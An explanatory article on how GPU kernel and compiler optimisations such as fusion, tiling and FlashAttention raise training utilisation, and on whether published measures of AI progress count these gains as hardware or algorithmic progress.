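# Is faster low-level code hardware progress or software progress? How GPU kernels and compilers are counted in measures of AI compute

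## What do measures of AI compute count, and what is a kernel?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Researchers usually call this arithmetic "compute", and they track it because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Apart from spending, they usually divide the causes of AI progress into hardware (chips that do more operations per dollar) and algorithms (methods that need fewer operations to reach the same capability). The low-level code that turns a model's mathematics into instructions for a particular chip also improves, but it doesn't clearly fit either category.

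Suppose a team trains a language model on 1,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and the run takes 30 days. An engineer then rewrites the kernel that was using most of that time. (A kernel is a small program that does one piece of the model's arithmetic on the chip.) The team trains the same model again on the same data and the same chips. This time the run takes 20 days, and the finished model is equally good. Did the hardware improve, or the software?

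The team changed only code, which suggests software progress, but it kept the same model design and training method, which are what most people mean by AI algorithms. Each chip now does more arithmetic per second, as it would if the team had bought faster chips. Timing the run can't show whether the gain should count as hardware or software progress. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) observes that a task finishes sooner with either better software on the same hardware or faster hardware running the same software.

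### What runs on the chip

An ordinary processor, or CPU, runs a few tens of instruction sequences, called threads, at once and runs each as fast as it can. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its chips explains that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, each more slowly, and does far more work in total. This suits neural networks, because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and a GPU can calculate thousands of entries at once.

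An H100 contains 132 processing blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Each has its own small, very fast memory, and all of them share a larger, slower one. Each also has Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small blocks of matrices and add up the results. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) puts the Tensor Cores of a single multiprocessor at 4,096 operations per clock cycle, compared with 256 for its general-purpose units. Code that doesn't use the Tensor Cores therefore leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle.

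NVIDIA's *Programming Model* defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU. The main program runs on a CPU and launches the kernel. The GPU then starts many threads, often millions, that all run the kernel's code on different pieces of the data. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might add two lists of numbers. Training a model is a very long series of such launches. Most developers write few kernels because NVIDIA supplies libraries of ready-made ones tuned to each generation of chip. Two kernels can do the same calculation and give the same answer, apart from rounding, but differ greatly in speed.

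A compiler is a program that translates a model's code into instructions for a particular chip, and it can rearrange the work. OpenXLA, a compiler project for machine learning, gives the example of multiplying two lists of numbers together, adding a third list, then summing the result. Without the compiler, the GPU runs a separate kernel for each of the three steps and passes the results between them through the chip's main memory. The compiler can fuse the three kernels into one that keeps the intermediate numbers next to the circuits that need them. If each list holds a million numbers, both versions do a million multiplications and just under two million additions, so the fused version saves time purely by moving less data.

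### Operations, formats and peaks

One addition or multiplication of this sort is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (floating point is the computer's form of scientific notation). FLOP measure the amount of work, and FLOP/s, the number done per second, measures speed. Mathematically, multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K FLOP on any chip. In practice, kernels do slightly more because they pad matrices to convenient sizes. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2–3% for large matrices of well-chosen dimensions.

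The number format is how the chip stores each number, especially how many bits it uses: 16 in BF16, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but lets the chip process more of them per second. Many counts of compute don't adjust for this difference. *Estimation*, the guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts every operation equally, whatever its format.

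Peak throughput is the most operations per second a chip can do in a given format. Pedersen and colleagues set out the multiplication that gives it. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, each does 4,096 operations per clock tick in a 16-bit format, and the Tensor Cores' clock runs at up to 1.83 billion ticks per second. The product is 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s), which matches NVIDIA's specification. In FP8 the figure doubles to 1,978 TFLOP/s. Datasheets also list a number marked "with sparsity" that is twice the ordinary one. CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance*, a cloud company's guide for its customers, advises against using it because published utilisation figures do not use it. All of these peaks describe the chip's circuits and do not depend on the quality of the code it runs.

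### Utilisation

Real training runs fall well short of the peak because the arithmetic circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Engineers calculate model FLOP utilisation (MFU) by dividing the number of operations the model's mathematics requires by the time taken, then dividing the result by the peak. For hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU), they instead use the number of operations the chip actually performed.

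HFU and MFU can differ when teams repeat calculations to save memory. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them all can fill the chip's memory, so teams often discard some and recompute them when needed. The repeated work counts towards HFU but not MFU.

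In a simplified example, a chip can perform at most 1,000 operations per second (real chips are about a trillion times faster). One training step requires 3,000 operations, 1,000 for the forward pass and 2,000 for the backward pass. To save memory, the team repeats the forward pass, so the chip performs 4,000 operations, which takes eight seconds. HFU is 4,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 1,000, or 50%, and MFU is 3,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 1,000, or 37.5%. If the team then finds enough memory to store the intermediate results, it can stop repeating the forward pass. At the same number of operations per second, the step now takes six seconds. Training is a third faster and MFU rises to 50%, but HFU stays at 50%.

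Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) reported a very similar case in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, where they avoided most of the repeated work. On 512 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, a training step for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fell from 94.4 seconds to 71.5. They reported an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% after the change. The step times imply an MFU of about 43% and an HFU of about 57% before it, so HFU barely changed even though training became faster. MFU is therefore the better guide to how much useful work a chip does.

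MFU is only as accurate as the count of operations behind it. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job with a reported MFU of 54%, but the formula had overstated the model's operations about threefold, and the corrected figure was 18%. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, though many do worse. The clusters that Pedersen and colleagues reviewed inside NVIDIA averaged about 20%, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main phase of training on B300s, a much newer NVIDIA chip. A chip with a high peak can still be fast at a low MFU. At 21% of its 2,250 TFLOP/s peak, a B300 performs about 470 TFLOP/s, more than an H100 does at 45%.

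### From money to capability

With these terms the whole route from a budget to a capable model fits in one line:

dollars × chip-hours per dollar × peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation × capability per operation

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. In the table below, the team from the opening case rents its H100s at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, and its MFU with the old kernel was 30%.

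| Factor | What moves it | Old kernel | New kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The budget | $1.44 million | $0.96 million |
| Chip-hours per dollar | Chip prices and rents, electricity, how long chips last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Peak operations per chip-hour | Chip design, number format | 3.56 × 10¹⁸ | 3.56 × 10¹⁸ |
| Utilisation (MFU) | Kernels, compilers, memory movement, communication between chips | 30% | 45% |
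| Capability per operation | Model design, training method, data | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Multiplying the first four factors gives the number of operations that went into the model, about 7.7 × 10²³ in both columns. The rewritten kernel raised utilisation by half, so the team spent a third less for the same result.

Most low-level optimisation enters the product by raising utilisation. A new kernel may also make a coarser number format usable, which moves the run to a higher peak as well. Some gains in utilisation take little engineering. On one run with 256 H100s, Pedersen and colleagues traced low utilisation to a debugging option left on by mistake, which made the software check every exchange of data between chips. Switching it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold, though this was neither an advance in machine learning nor a better chip. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 30% can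 gain at most a factor of 3.3 on the same chips in the same format. The other factors either have no ceiling or are far below it.

A common simplification has only two conversions. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) convert dollars into operations using hardware price-performance, and operations into performance using algorithmic efficiency. Their combined measure, performance for a given investment, captures the gain in the opening case, because the same model now costs less. Algorithmic efficiency, however, is unchanged, because the model needs just as many operations as before. Price-performance is also unchanged if it is calculated, as is usual, from the peak throughput a dollar buys, so neither component accounts for the one-third drop in cost. Counting the operations a dollar actually delivers would fix this, but a rewritten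 kernel would then count as a hardware improvement.

A model trained with twice as many operations is not twice as capable, so analysts express the last factor in the product as a ratio. They divide the number of operations that the methods of some base year needed to reach a given capability by the number that current methods need. Effective compute is the number of operations performed multiplied by that ratio. A 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter defines it this way, and the organisation's forecasting tool, *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, distinguishes "physical FLOP" from "effective FLOP" on the same principle. If today's methods need a quarter of the operations that those of 2020 did, the run in the opening case has an effective compute of four times 7.7 × 10²³, or about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations by 2020 methods, with or without the new kernel.

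### The opening case in three units

The number of operations therefore stays the same if the team trains the same model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes low-level optimisations as work that "wouldn't show up in a FLOP metric" but matters just as much for cost. If the team instead keeps its chips running for the full 30 days, it performs 50% more operations, about 1.15 × 10²⁴, and trains a bigger model or uses more data. Anyone tracking operations would then record the gain as growth in compute, along with growth from buying more chips.

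The new kernel cut the chip-hours needed to train the same model from 720,000 to 480,000, a fall of a third, so it is natural to say that training became 1.5 times as efficient. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, another LessWrong post, uses a list of factors much like the one above and groups them in two ways. If the unit is operations, MFU belongs with the resources that went into the model. If the unit is chip-hours, adjusted for the peak speed of different chips, MFU belongs with the efficiency of the method. The post treats the groupings as equally valid. However, a new training method that needed a third fewer operations would have cut chip-hours by the same amount as the new kernel, so only a count of operations would distinguish the two.

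A dollar figure combines more factors, including the rental price of chips. The cost fell from $1.44 million to $0.96 million, but it would have fallen just as much with the old kernel if the rent had dropped from $2 to $1.33 per chip-hour. The total is enough to know what a model costs to train, but explaining why the cost fell requires the separate factors.

A count of operations can also depend on chip-time, because developers often do not publish the count and outsiders have to estimate it. One method in Epoch AI's guide multiplies chip-time by peak throughput and by utilisation. For an image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100, at 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Someone who applied the method to the second run in the opening case, without knowing about the new kernel, and kept the 30% would estimate 5.1 × 10²³ operations,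 when the true figure is 7.7 × 10²³. The model would appear to have reached the same capability with a third fewer operations, and the faster kernel would be recorded as a better algorithm. When it has enough information, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, which requires no guess about utilisation.

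## How does low-level optimisation get more work out of the same chip?

The arithmetic circuits on AI chips are so fast that fetching numbers from memory often takes longer than calculating with them. Most low-level optimisation therefore either moves less data or moves data while the circuits are doing other calculations.

### The roofline model

Engineers work out how fast a kernel could possibly run with the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009) introduced in *Roofline*. It needs the chip's peak throughput, its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can move to and from main memory each second) and the kernel's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the kernel performs per byte moved. The attainable speed is the smaller of two figures:

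attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph with intensity along the bottom, the limit rises in a slope and then runs flat at the peak, like a roof.

NVIDIA lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second (3.35 TB/s), and the chip's BF16 peak is the 989 TFLOP/s worked out in the previous section. A kernel that performs 10 operations per byte can reach 3.35 trillion × 10, or 33.5 TFLOP/s, which is 3.4% of the peak. If an engineer halves the bytes the kernel moves without changing its arithmetic, it performs 20 operations per byte, can reach 67 TFLOP/s and finishes in half the time. A chip with double the peak but the same memory bandwidth would run the original kernel no faster.

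The slope meets the flat part at 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Course slides from ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing school run by Argonne National Laboratory, call this point the machine balance. Kernels below it are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound. Adding two long lists in BF16 takes one operation for every six bytes (two numbers in, one out, two bytes each), so it can't exceed about 0.06% of the H100's peak. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes 137 billion operations on about 100 million bytes. That is about 1,365 operations per byte, which makes it comfortably compute-bound. Even for compute-bound kernels, *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, puts the practical limit for an H100 at 80–85% of its peak.

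A neural network contains both sorts of work, and a small share of the operations can take a large share of the time. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (Horace He 2022) gives figures for BERT, an early language model. Only 0.2% of its operations were not matrix multiplication. But the chip ran them at 1/250 to 1/700 of the rate it reached on matrix multiplications, so they took at least half as long as the matrix multiplications did.

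New chips tend to make memory bandwidth a tighter limit, because peak throughput has grown faster than bandwidth. Williams and colleagues compared two generations of an AMD processor and found that the newer one had more than four times the peak throughput but the same bandwidth. To reach the peak, a kernel had to perform 4.4 operations per byte, up from 1.0. By NVIDIA's figures, peak BF16 throughput rose 3.2-fold from the A100 (40 GB version) to the H100, while bandwidth rose only about 2.2-fold, so the requirement went from about 200 operations per byte to 295. A kernel that performed only enough operations per byte to reach the A100's peak would leave part of an H100 idle until somebody rewrote it.

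### Fusion, tiling, overlap and tuning

Fusion is the simplest way to move less data. In the earlier example, a compiler fused three kernels that multiply two lists, add a third and sum the result. If each list holds n numbers, the first kernel reads 2n and writes n, the second does the same, and the third reads n, so together they move about 7n numbers. The fused kernel reads the three lists and writes a single total, so it moves about 3n. For lists too long to stay in the chip's caches, the fused kernel should run about 2.3 times as fast as the three separate ones.

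Extra arithmetic can therefore add almost no running time. Horace He points out that a fused kernel that applies cosine to every number twice takes hardly longer than one that applies it once, because both read and write the same amount of data. He also used an A100 to time a fused kernel that repeatedly doubled every number in a list. The running time barely changed until the kernel was doing about 64 multiplications per number.

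Tiling helps when a kernel needs the same numbers many times, as in matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. A kernel that fetched both from memory afresh for every entry would perform only half an operation per byte in BF16. Engineers therefore cut the matrices into tiles small enough for the fast memory beside the circuits. The kernel loads a tile from each matrix and does every multiplication that involves the pair before it fetches more. How To Scale Your Model gives the number of operations per byte loaded as mn ÷ (m + n) for a kernel that builds up the result in blocks of m by n entries. Blocks of 128 by 128 give 64 operations per byte, 128 times as many as the kernel without tiling. This is still short of 295, but the H100's multiprocessors also share a 50 MB cache, and many of the repeated loads come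 from there instead of main memory.

Overlap saves time by fetching the next tile of data while the circuits work on the current one. The amount of data moved stays the same. If the arithmetic takes six milliseconds and the transfers take four, they take ten milliseconds one after the other and six with perfect overlap. The total can't be shorter than the longer of the two, so overlap can at best halve the time, and only when the two are equal.

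The same reasoning applies to communication between chips. *All About Rooflines* gives the example of two of Google's TPU chips that each multiply half of a pair of matrices, then exchange partial sums over a link that carries 45 billion bytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the dimension along which the matrices are split exceeds about 8,755. Below that, the link's speed is the limit, however good the kernels are.

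The CPU has to launch every kernel, which also takes time. When Horace He tested PyTorch, the framework many researchers use to write their models, it could issue about 280,000 very small operations a second. An A100 at its peak could do about 1.1 billion FLOP in the time it takes to issue one. PyTorch normally hides this delay by queuing kernels ahead of the GPU, but if the kernels are short, the queue empties and the GPU waits. NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs feature removes most of the delay by recording a sequence of launches and replaying it.

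All of these techniques involve choices that are hard to make without testing. Small tiles require more repeated loads, but large ones may not fit in the fast memory, and the best size depends on the chip, the number format and the shape of the matrices. Automatic tuning software generates many versions of a kernel, times them on the actual chip and keeps the fastest.

### What compilers do without a human writing the kernel

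Engineers can do all this by hand in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, but the work is slow and specialised. Triton, a language and compiler from OpenAI, automates part of it. The programmer still writes the kernel, in a syntax like Python's, but describes operations on whole blocks of numbers. The compiler works out how to divide each block among threads and where to keep it. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls Triton the de facto language for fusing operations by hand. It also lists newer alternatives, including Helion, which automates more of the tuning, and Gluon and CuTeDSL, which expose more of the chip to programmers who want more speed.

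XLA and torch.compile start from the model's own code, so nobody has to write a kernel. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how torch.compile does this. PyTorch ordinarily runs each operation as soon as it reaches it, without knowing what comes next, so it can't fuse operations. The first part of torch.compile therefore intercepts the program just before it runs and extracts a graph of its operations. The second part finds every pair of operations it could legally fuse, ranks the pairs partly by how much memory traffic each fusion would save, fuses the best ones and repeats until no possible fusions remain. It then writes a Triton kernel for each group, which Triton translates for the GPU. XLA plays a similar role for the frameworks TensorFlow and JAX. Its first step is easier with JAX, because JAX users already have to write programs in a form that XLA can handle.

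Matrix multiplication is a partial exception, because torch.compile fills in a template that engineers optimised by hand instead of generating the kernel from scratch (*Insum*, 2025). Before *Insum* extended the compiler, it turned an unusual matrix multiplication that didn't fit the template into plain multiplications and sums, which left the Tensor Cores unused.

Ansel and colleagues tested torch.compile on more than 180 models on an A100 and found that, on average, it ran them 2.27 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch and trained them 1.41 times as fast. Those models came from public collections, and the compiler has done much worse on workloads that engineers had already tried to speed up. *Trident* (2026) tested language models on NVIDIA's H800 and found that torch.compile ran at 0.86 to 1.03 times the speed of the uncompiled version, so it often slowed them down. *Tile-Level Activation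 Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) studied a common pattern in language models, where two matrix multiplications with different weights feed into one step. Hand-written kernels fused the whole pattern and, on small batches, ran 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. The compiler couldn't merge the two multiplications, and its version ran at 0.35 to 0.94 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch.

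Speed-ups like these are only comparable if the calculation stays the same. In its tests of torch.compile, *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) fixed the number format, so that speed gained from lower precision wouldn't be counted as a compiler gain, and compared the compiled outputs with the uncompiled ones. Comparing outputs matters because compiler bugs can make models return wrong results without any error message, as *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) documents.

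### FlashAttention: more operations in less time

The FlashAttention kernel (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest example of a gain that does not show up in a count of operations. Faster versions have since replaced it, but the original paper reports operations, memory traffic and time side by side.

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) use information from the others. Each token has a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The model multiplies a token's query by every token's key to get a row of scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax), and takes the weighted average of the values. A text of N tokens therefore produces an N × N matrix of scores.

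The standard implementation used one kernel for each step. The first wrote the score matrix to main memory, the second read it back and wrote a matrix of weights, and the third read the weights. In one of the paper's tests, on a version of GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens, each score matrix had about a million entries. There was a separate matrix for each of 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) in each of 64 texts, which made roughly 1.07 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, each read or write moved more than 2 GB.

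FlashAttention never stores the full score matrix. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks, loads a few blocks into the fast memory, calculates their scores there and uses them immediately. Softmax complicates this because each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials across the entire row, and the kernel has processed only part of the row. So the kernel keeps a running sum and corrects its earlier result as it processes each new block.

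Suppose the first block of a row holds two tokens whose exponentials are 2 and 6 and whose values are 10 and 20. The sum is 8 and the weighted average is 17.5. The next block holds one token with exponential 8 and value 30. The kernel updates the sum to 16 and the average to (8 × 17.5 + 8 × 30) ÷ 16, which is 23.75. Working on the full row at once gives the same number. (The real kernel also tracks the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from growing too large for the number format.)

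Training adds a complication, because the backward pass needs the attention weights again. The standard method reads them from memory. FlashAttention keeps only its output and the softmax statistics for each row, then recalculates the scores and weights block by block from the queries and keys. This is extra arithmetic, but the circuits would otherwise have been waiting for data. For the forward and backward passes together on an A100, Dao and colleagues measured:

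| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed (standard = 1) | 1 | 1.13 | 13% more |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB | 89% less |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms | 5.7 times as fast |

The roofline model accounts for most of this. At 1.5 TB/s, an A100 needs at least 27 milliseconds to move standard attention's 40.3 GB, well over half the time that standard attention took. It can move FlashAttention's 4.4 GB in about three milliseconds, so memory was no longer the main limit. In tests of different block sizes, larger blocks reduced memory traffic and running time until they reached about 256, when other limits such as arithmetic took over.

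The running-sum trick predates FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues credit earlier work, including an algorithm by Rabe and Staats that also calculated attention in blocks without storing the matrix. That algorithm was designed to reduce the memory that attention occupies at any one time, and it ran at about the speed of the standard method or slightly slower. FlashAttention was faster because it organised the same calculation to reduce traffic between the two kinds of memory.

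FlashAttention made this part of the model run 5.7 times faster, but measured by operations performed, it would count as a 13% loss in efficiency. A count based on the model's design, which Epoch AI prefers, would show no change, since the model requires the same operations as before. For this kernel, MFU would also rise by a factor of 5.7, while HFU would rise by a factor of about 6.5 because it includes the recalculated scores.

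An algorithm that needs fewer operations can still take longer to run. Before 2022, researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention that need far fewer operations on long texts, but Dao and colleagues note that many of them saved no actual time. In a benchmark with texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention trained models 2.4 times as fast as standard attention. Five of the six approximate methods in the comparison were slower than FlashAttention, although they would have looked better in a table of operation counts. The slowest was only 1.3 times as fast as standard attention.

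Dao and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on eight A100s with three implementations, and all three models reached the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2. Training took 9.5 days with the popular HuggingFace code, 4.7 with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was 3.5 times as fast as HuggingFace and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. The speed-up was much smaller for BERT, where training took 20.0 minutes with NVIDIA's record-setting code and 17.4 with FlashAttention.

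Some of the saved time also went into training a better model. With texts four times as long, FlashAttention trained GPT-2 in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM on the short texts, and perplexity fell to 17.5. The improvement came from the longer texts, which the kernel made practical to train on.

*FlashAttention* (2022) noted as a limitation that every new variant of attention needed its own hand-written kernel. It suggested that compilers might eventually generate these kernels from ordinary code. *Flashlight* (2025), an extension to torch.compile, is one attempt to do that.

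### Amdahl's law

FlashAttention made attention 5.7 times as fast, but no GPT-2 training run in the paper sped up by that much. Amdahl's law, an old rule in computing, explains why. If a kernel takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Making a kernel faster shortens only the part of a training run spent in that kernel. Suppose the kernel takes three days of the 30-day run from the previous section. Making it ten times as fast cuts those three days to 0.3, so the run takes 27.3 days, a saving of 9%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would only cut the run to 27 days. If the kernel instead takes 20 of the 30 days, doubling its speed saves ten days, the same saving as in the original example. Estimating how much a faster kernel shortens training therefore requires knowing how much of the training time the kernel took.

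In production at Meta, Zhu and colleagues used torch.compile's kernel generator to train a recommendation model on MTIA-2i, a chip Meta designed for itself. The generated kernels were 31% faster than the hand-written ones they replaced. But they accounted for only 22% of the running time in the parts of the model that the compiler handled, so by Amdahl's law those parts should run about 5.5% faster. Other parts of the model ran outside the compiler, and the throughput of the whole model rose by 4%.

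The share has to be measured in time, because a count of operations would hide slow steps like BERT's. A kernel's share also shrinks as engineers speed it up. When the 20-day kernel becomes twice as fast, it falls from two-thirds of the run to half, and doubling its speed again saves five days instead of ten.

### What an optimisation changes

Low-level optimisations differ in how far they reach into the calculation, and this affects how each one appears in a measure of progress. It is useful to sort them by what they change:

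| What changes | Examples | Operations performed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the speed | Overlap, most fusion, choice of tile size, CUDA Graphs | The same | The same, apart from rounding |
| The arithmetic but not the result | FlashAttention, storing intermediate results instead of recomputing them | More or fewer | The same, apart from rounding |
| The result slightly | Coarser number formats such as FP8 | About the same, but each is cheaper | Slightly different |
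| The model itself | Skipping parts of attention, sharing keys and values between heads | Usually fewer | That of a different model |

Optimised code can give slightly different results because computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Changing the tile size is enough to cause this. The differences normally don't matter, and Dao and colleagues found that FlashAttention gave the same training curves as the standard code. Occasionally, though, they are large enough to cause problems. When Zhu and colleagues moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to Meta's chip, one gave results outside the permitted tolerance because the two kinds of chip handle mixed number formats differently. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines training runs that break down when FlashAttention is combined with a low-precision number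 format, so an optimisation that seems to change the result only slightly can still ruin the model.

The same software can include both a faster kernel and a change to the model. The FlashAttention paper also introduced a block-sparse version that skips chosen blocks of the score matrix. On the benchmark of longer texts, this version was 2.8 times as fast as standard attention, compared with 2.4 for the exact version, and its average accuracy was almost the same (59.6% and 59.8%). But it leaves out connections between tokens that the original model had, so researchers have to test this approximation on each new task.

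Developers also often combine different kinds of changes. Many language models now let several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which changes the model and leaves less data to move. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that this sharing increases FlashAttention's savings. If a team adopts both at once and its model runs three times as fast, there is no unique way to divide the gain between the kernel and the model's design.

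## Where do published measures of AI progress put these gains?

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress count training operations, and a kernel that runs the same operations faster doesn't change that count. Estimates in dollars include the gain, but usually in a category that also covers several other things. How a kernel's gain is classified therefore normally depends on the unit of measurement, not on what the researchers would call it.

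### Operations needed to match AlexNet

An early and influential estimate comes from two researchers then at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much less computation it took, as the years passed, to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They defined "as good" as 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They trained a series of newer designs and recorded when each one first matched AlexNet. The cost of getting there was a product of three numbers:

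operations per training image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations to train than AlexNet. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, while the original Moore's law would have made chips 11 times as efficient over the whole period. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. The factor of 44 depends somewhat on how long the original team trained AlexNet. It would have been 30 if they had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy.

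None of the three numbers depends on the hardware or the running time, so a kernel that runs twice as fast doesn't change the 44-fold figure. Hernandez and Brown counted operations because, in their experience, arithmetic speed usually limited research, rather than memory or communication. Where that holds, the number of operations is a fair proxy for time. It doesn't hold for memory-bound work, so using 44 times fewer operations doesn't guarantee a run that is 44 times shorter. Some of the designs in their comparison, including MobileNet and EfficientNet, rely on a type of layer that performs few operations per byte, which can make it memory-bound.

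Hernandez and Brown are not consistent about where utilisation belongs. They list lower-precision arithmetic, higher GPU utilisation and better kernels among the reasons why their 44-fold estimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency might be too low, which implies that these gains are algorithmic progress they did not measure. But when they discuss the dollar cost of training, they list algorithmic progress, hardware utilisation, Moore's law and cheaper cloud computing as separate factors.

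They counted operations, which supports the second list. A kernel doesn't change how many operations a design requires, so more data on kernels could not have raised the 44. To include kernels, they would have had to measure chip-time, which would also have included gains from faster chips unless they corrected for them.

The gain from a faster kernel could also be counted in a third place in the same paper. Hernandez and Brown multiply their efficiency gain by the growth in the number of operations that the largest training runs performed. Between 2012 and 2018, efficiency grew 25-fold (excluding EfficientNet, which came out a year later) and operations grew 300,000-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They then split the 300,000 into hardware, which they assume improved at the rate of Moore's law, and a remainder that they label money and parallelisation. If a lab doubled its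 utilisation from 20% to 40%, it would perform twice as many operations with the same chips and budget. That doubling would go into the remainder, as if the lab had spent more or used more chips at once.

### The DAWNBench comparison

DAWNBench was a public contest that began in 2017. One of its tasks was to train an ImageNet classifier to roughly the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used design, for as little money as possible. The original benchmark cost $2,323, and the best entry Hernandez and Brown cite cost $12.60, which is 184 times cheaper. By their count, the operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold.

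Dividing 184 by 10 does not give the share of the gain due to chips, cloud prices and utilisation, because the two figures compare different things. The tenfold fall is between ResNet and EfficientNet, designs about four years apart. The 184-fold fall is between contest entries over a much shorter period, and nothing links the cheapest entry to EfficientNet. If that entry needed half as many operations as the first, the remaining factor would be 92 rather than 18, and if it needed just as many, the remaining factor would be the full 184. A first entry that wasted a lot of chip-time would also make later gains look larger.

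A proper breakdown would require the operations, chip-hours, chip type and price for each of two entries. If the cheaper entry used half the operations, ran at three times the utilisation and rented chips with four times the peak throughput per dollar, its cost would be lower by a factor of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and each factor would have a known cause. Without those records, DAWNBench supports only Hernandez and Brown's modest conclusion that utilisation and cloud prices can make a notable difference to training costs.

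### A formula with two readings

Pilz and colleagues, whose two conversions appeared earlier, write them as a formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is hardware price-performance, which gives a budget of operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Whether a faster kernel counts toward f_h or f_a depends on whether that budget measures the operations the chips performed or the operations they could have performed at peak speed.

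The two readings give different results for the opening case. With the old kernel, the team spent $1.44 million on chip time. At peak throughput, the chips could have performed 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, but they performed 7.7 × 10²³.

If the budget is measured in operations performed, the new kernel raises f_h from 5.3 × 10¹⁷ to 8.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. The model still requires 7.7 × 10²³ operations, so f_a stays the same and the gain counts as hardware progress. If the budget is measured in operations the hardware could perform at peak speed, a dollar still buys 1.78 × 10¹⁸, so f_h stays the same. The team now reaches the same performance with a budget of 1.71 × 10²⁴ instead of 2.56 × 10²⁴, so the gain counts as algorithmic progress.

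Either reading works as long as both functions use it, but the evidence that Pilz and colleagues cite mixes the two. For hardware, they cite a study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which found that GPU price-performance, based on peak throughput, doubled about every two years. For algorithms, they cite Hernandez and Brown and a later study by Erdil and Besiroglu, which found that the operations needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months. Both algorithm studies count the operations that a model requires. A faster kernel therefore improves neither the hardware trend nor the algorithm trend, although it makes the model cheaper.

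Their example of falling costs gives some idea of how much might be missing. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. Over those four years, the hardware trend gives a factor of 4 and the algorithmic trend a factor of about 40, or about 160 together. That leaves a factor of about 1.25 for utilisation, cloud prices and everything else. This remainder is hard to trust because it depends so much on the starting cost. Using DAWNBench's $2,323 instead of $1,000 raises it to 2.9.

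Pilz and colleagues avoid the problem in their combined measure, which also includes advances that depend on both hardware and software. Their example is the move from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and 8-bit formats on Tensor Cores. Hobbhahn and colleagues had counted this move as a main driver of better hardware, although it also required new code.

### Software progress that leaves out kernels

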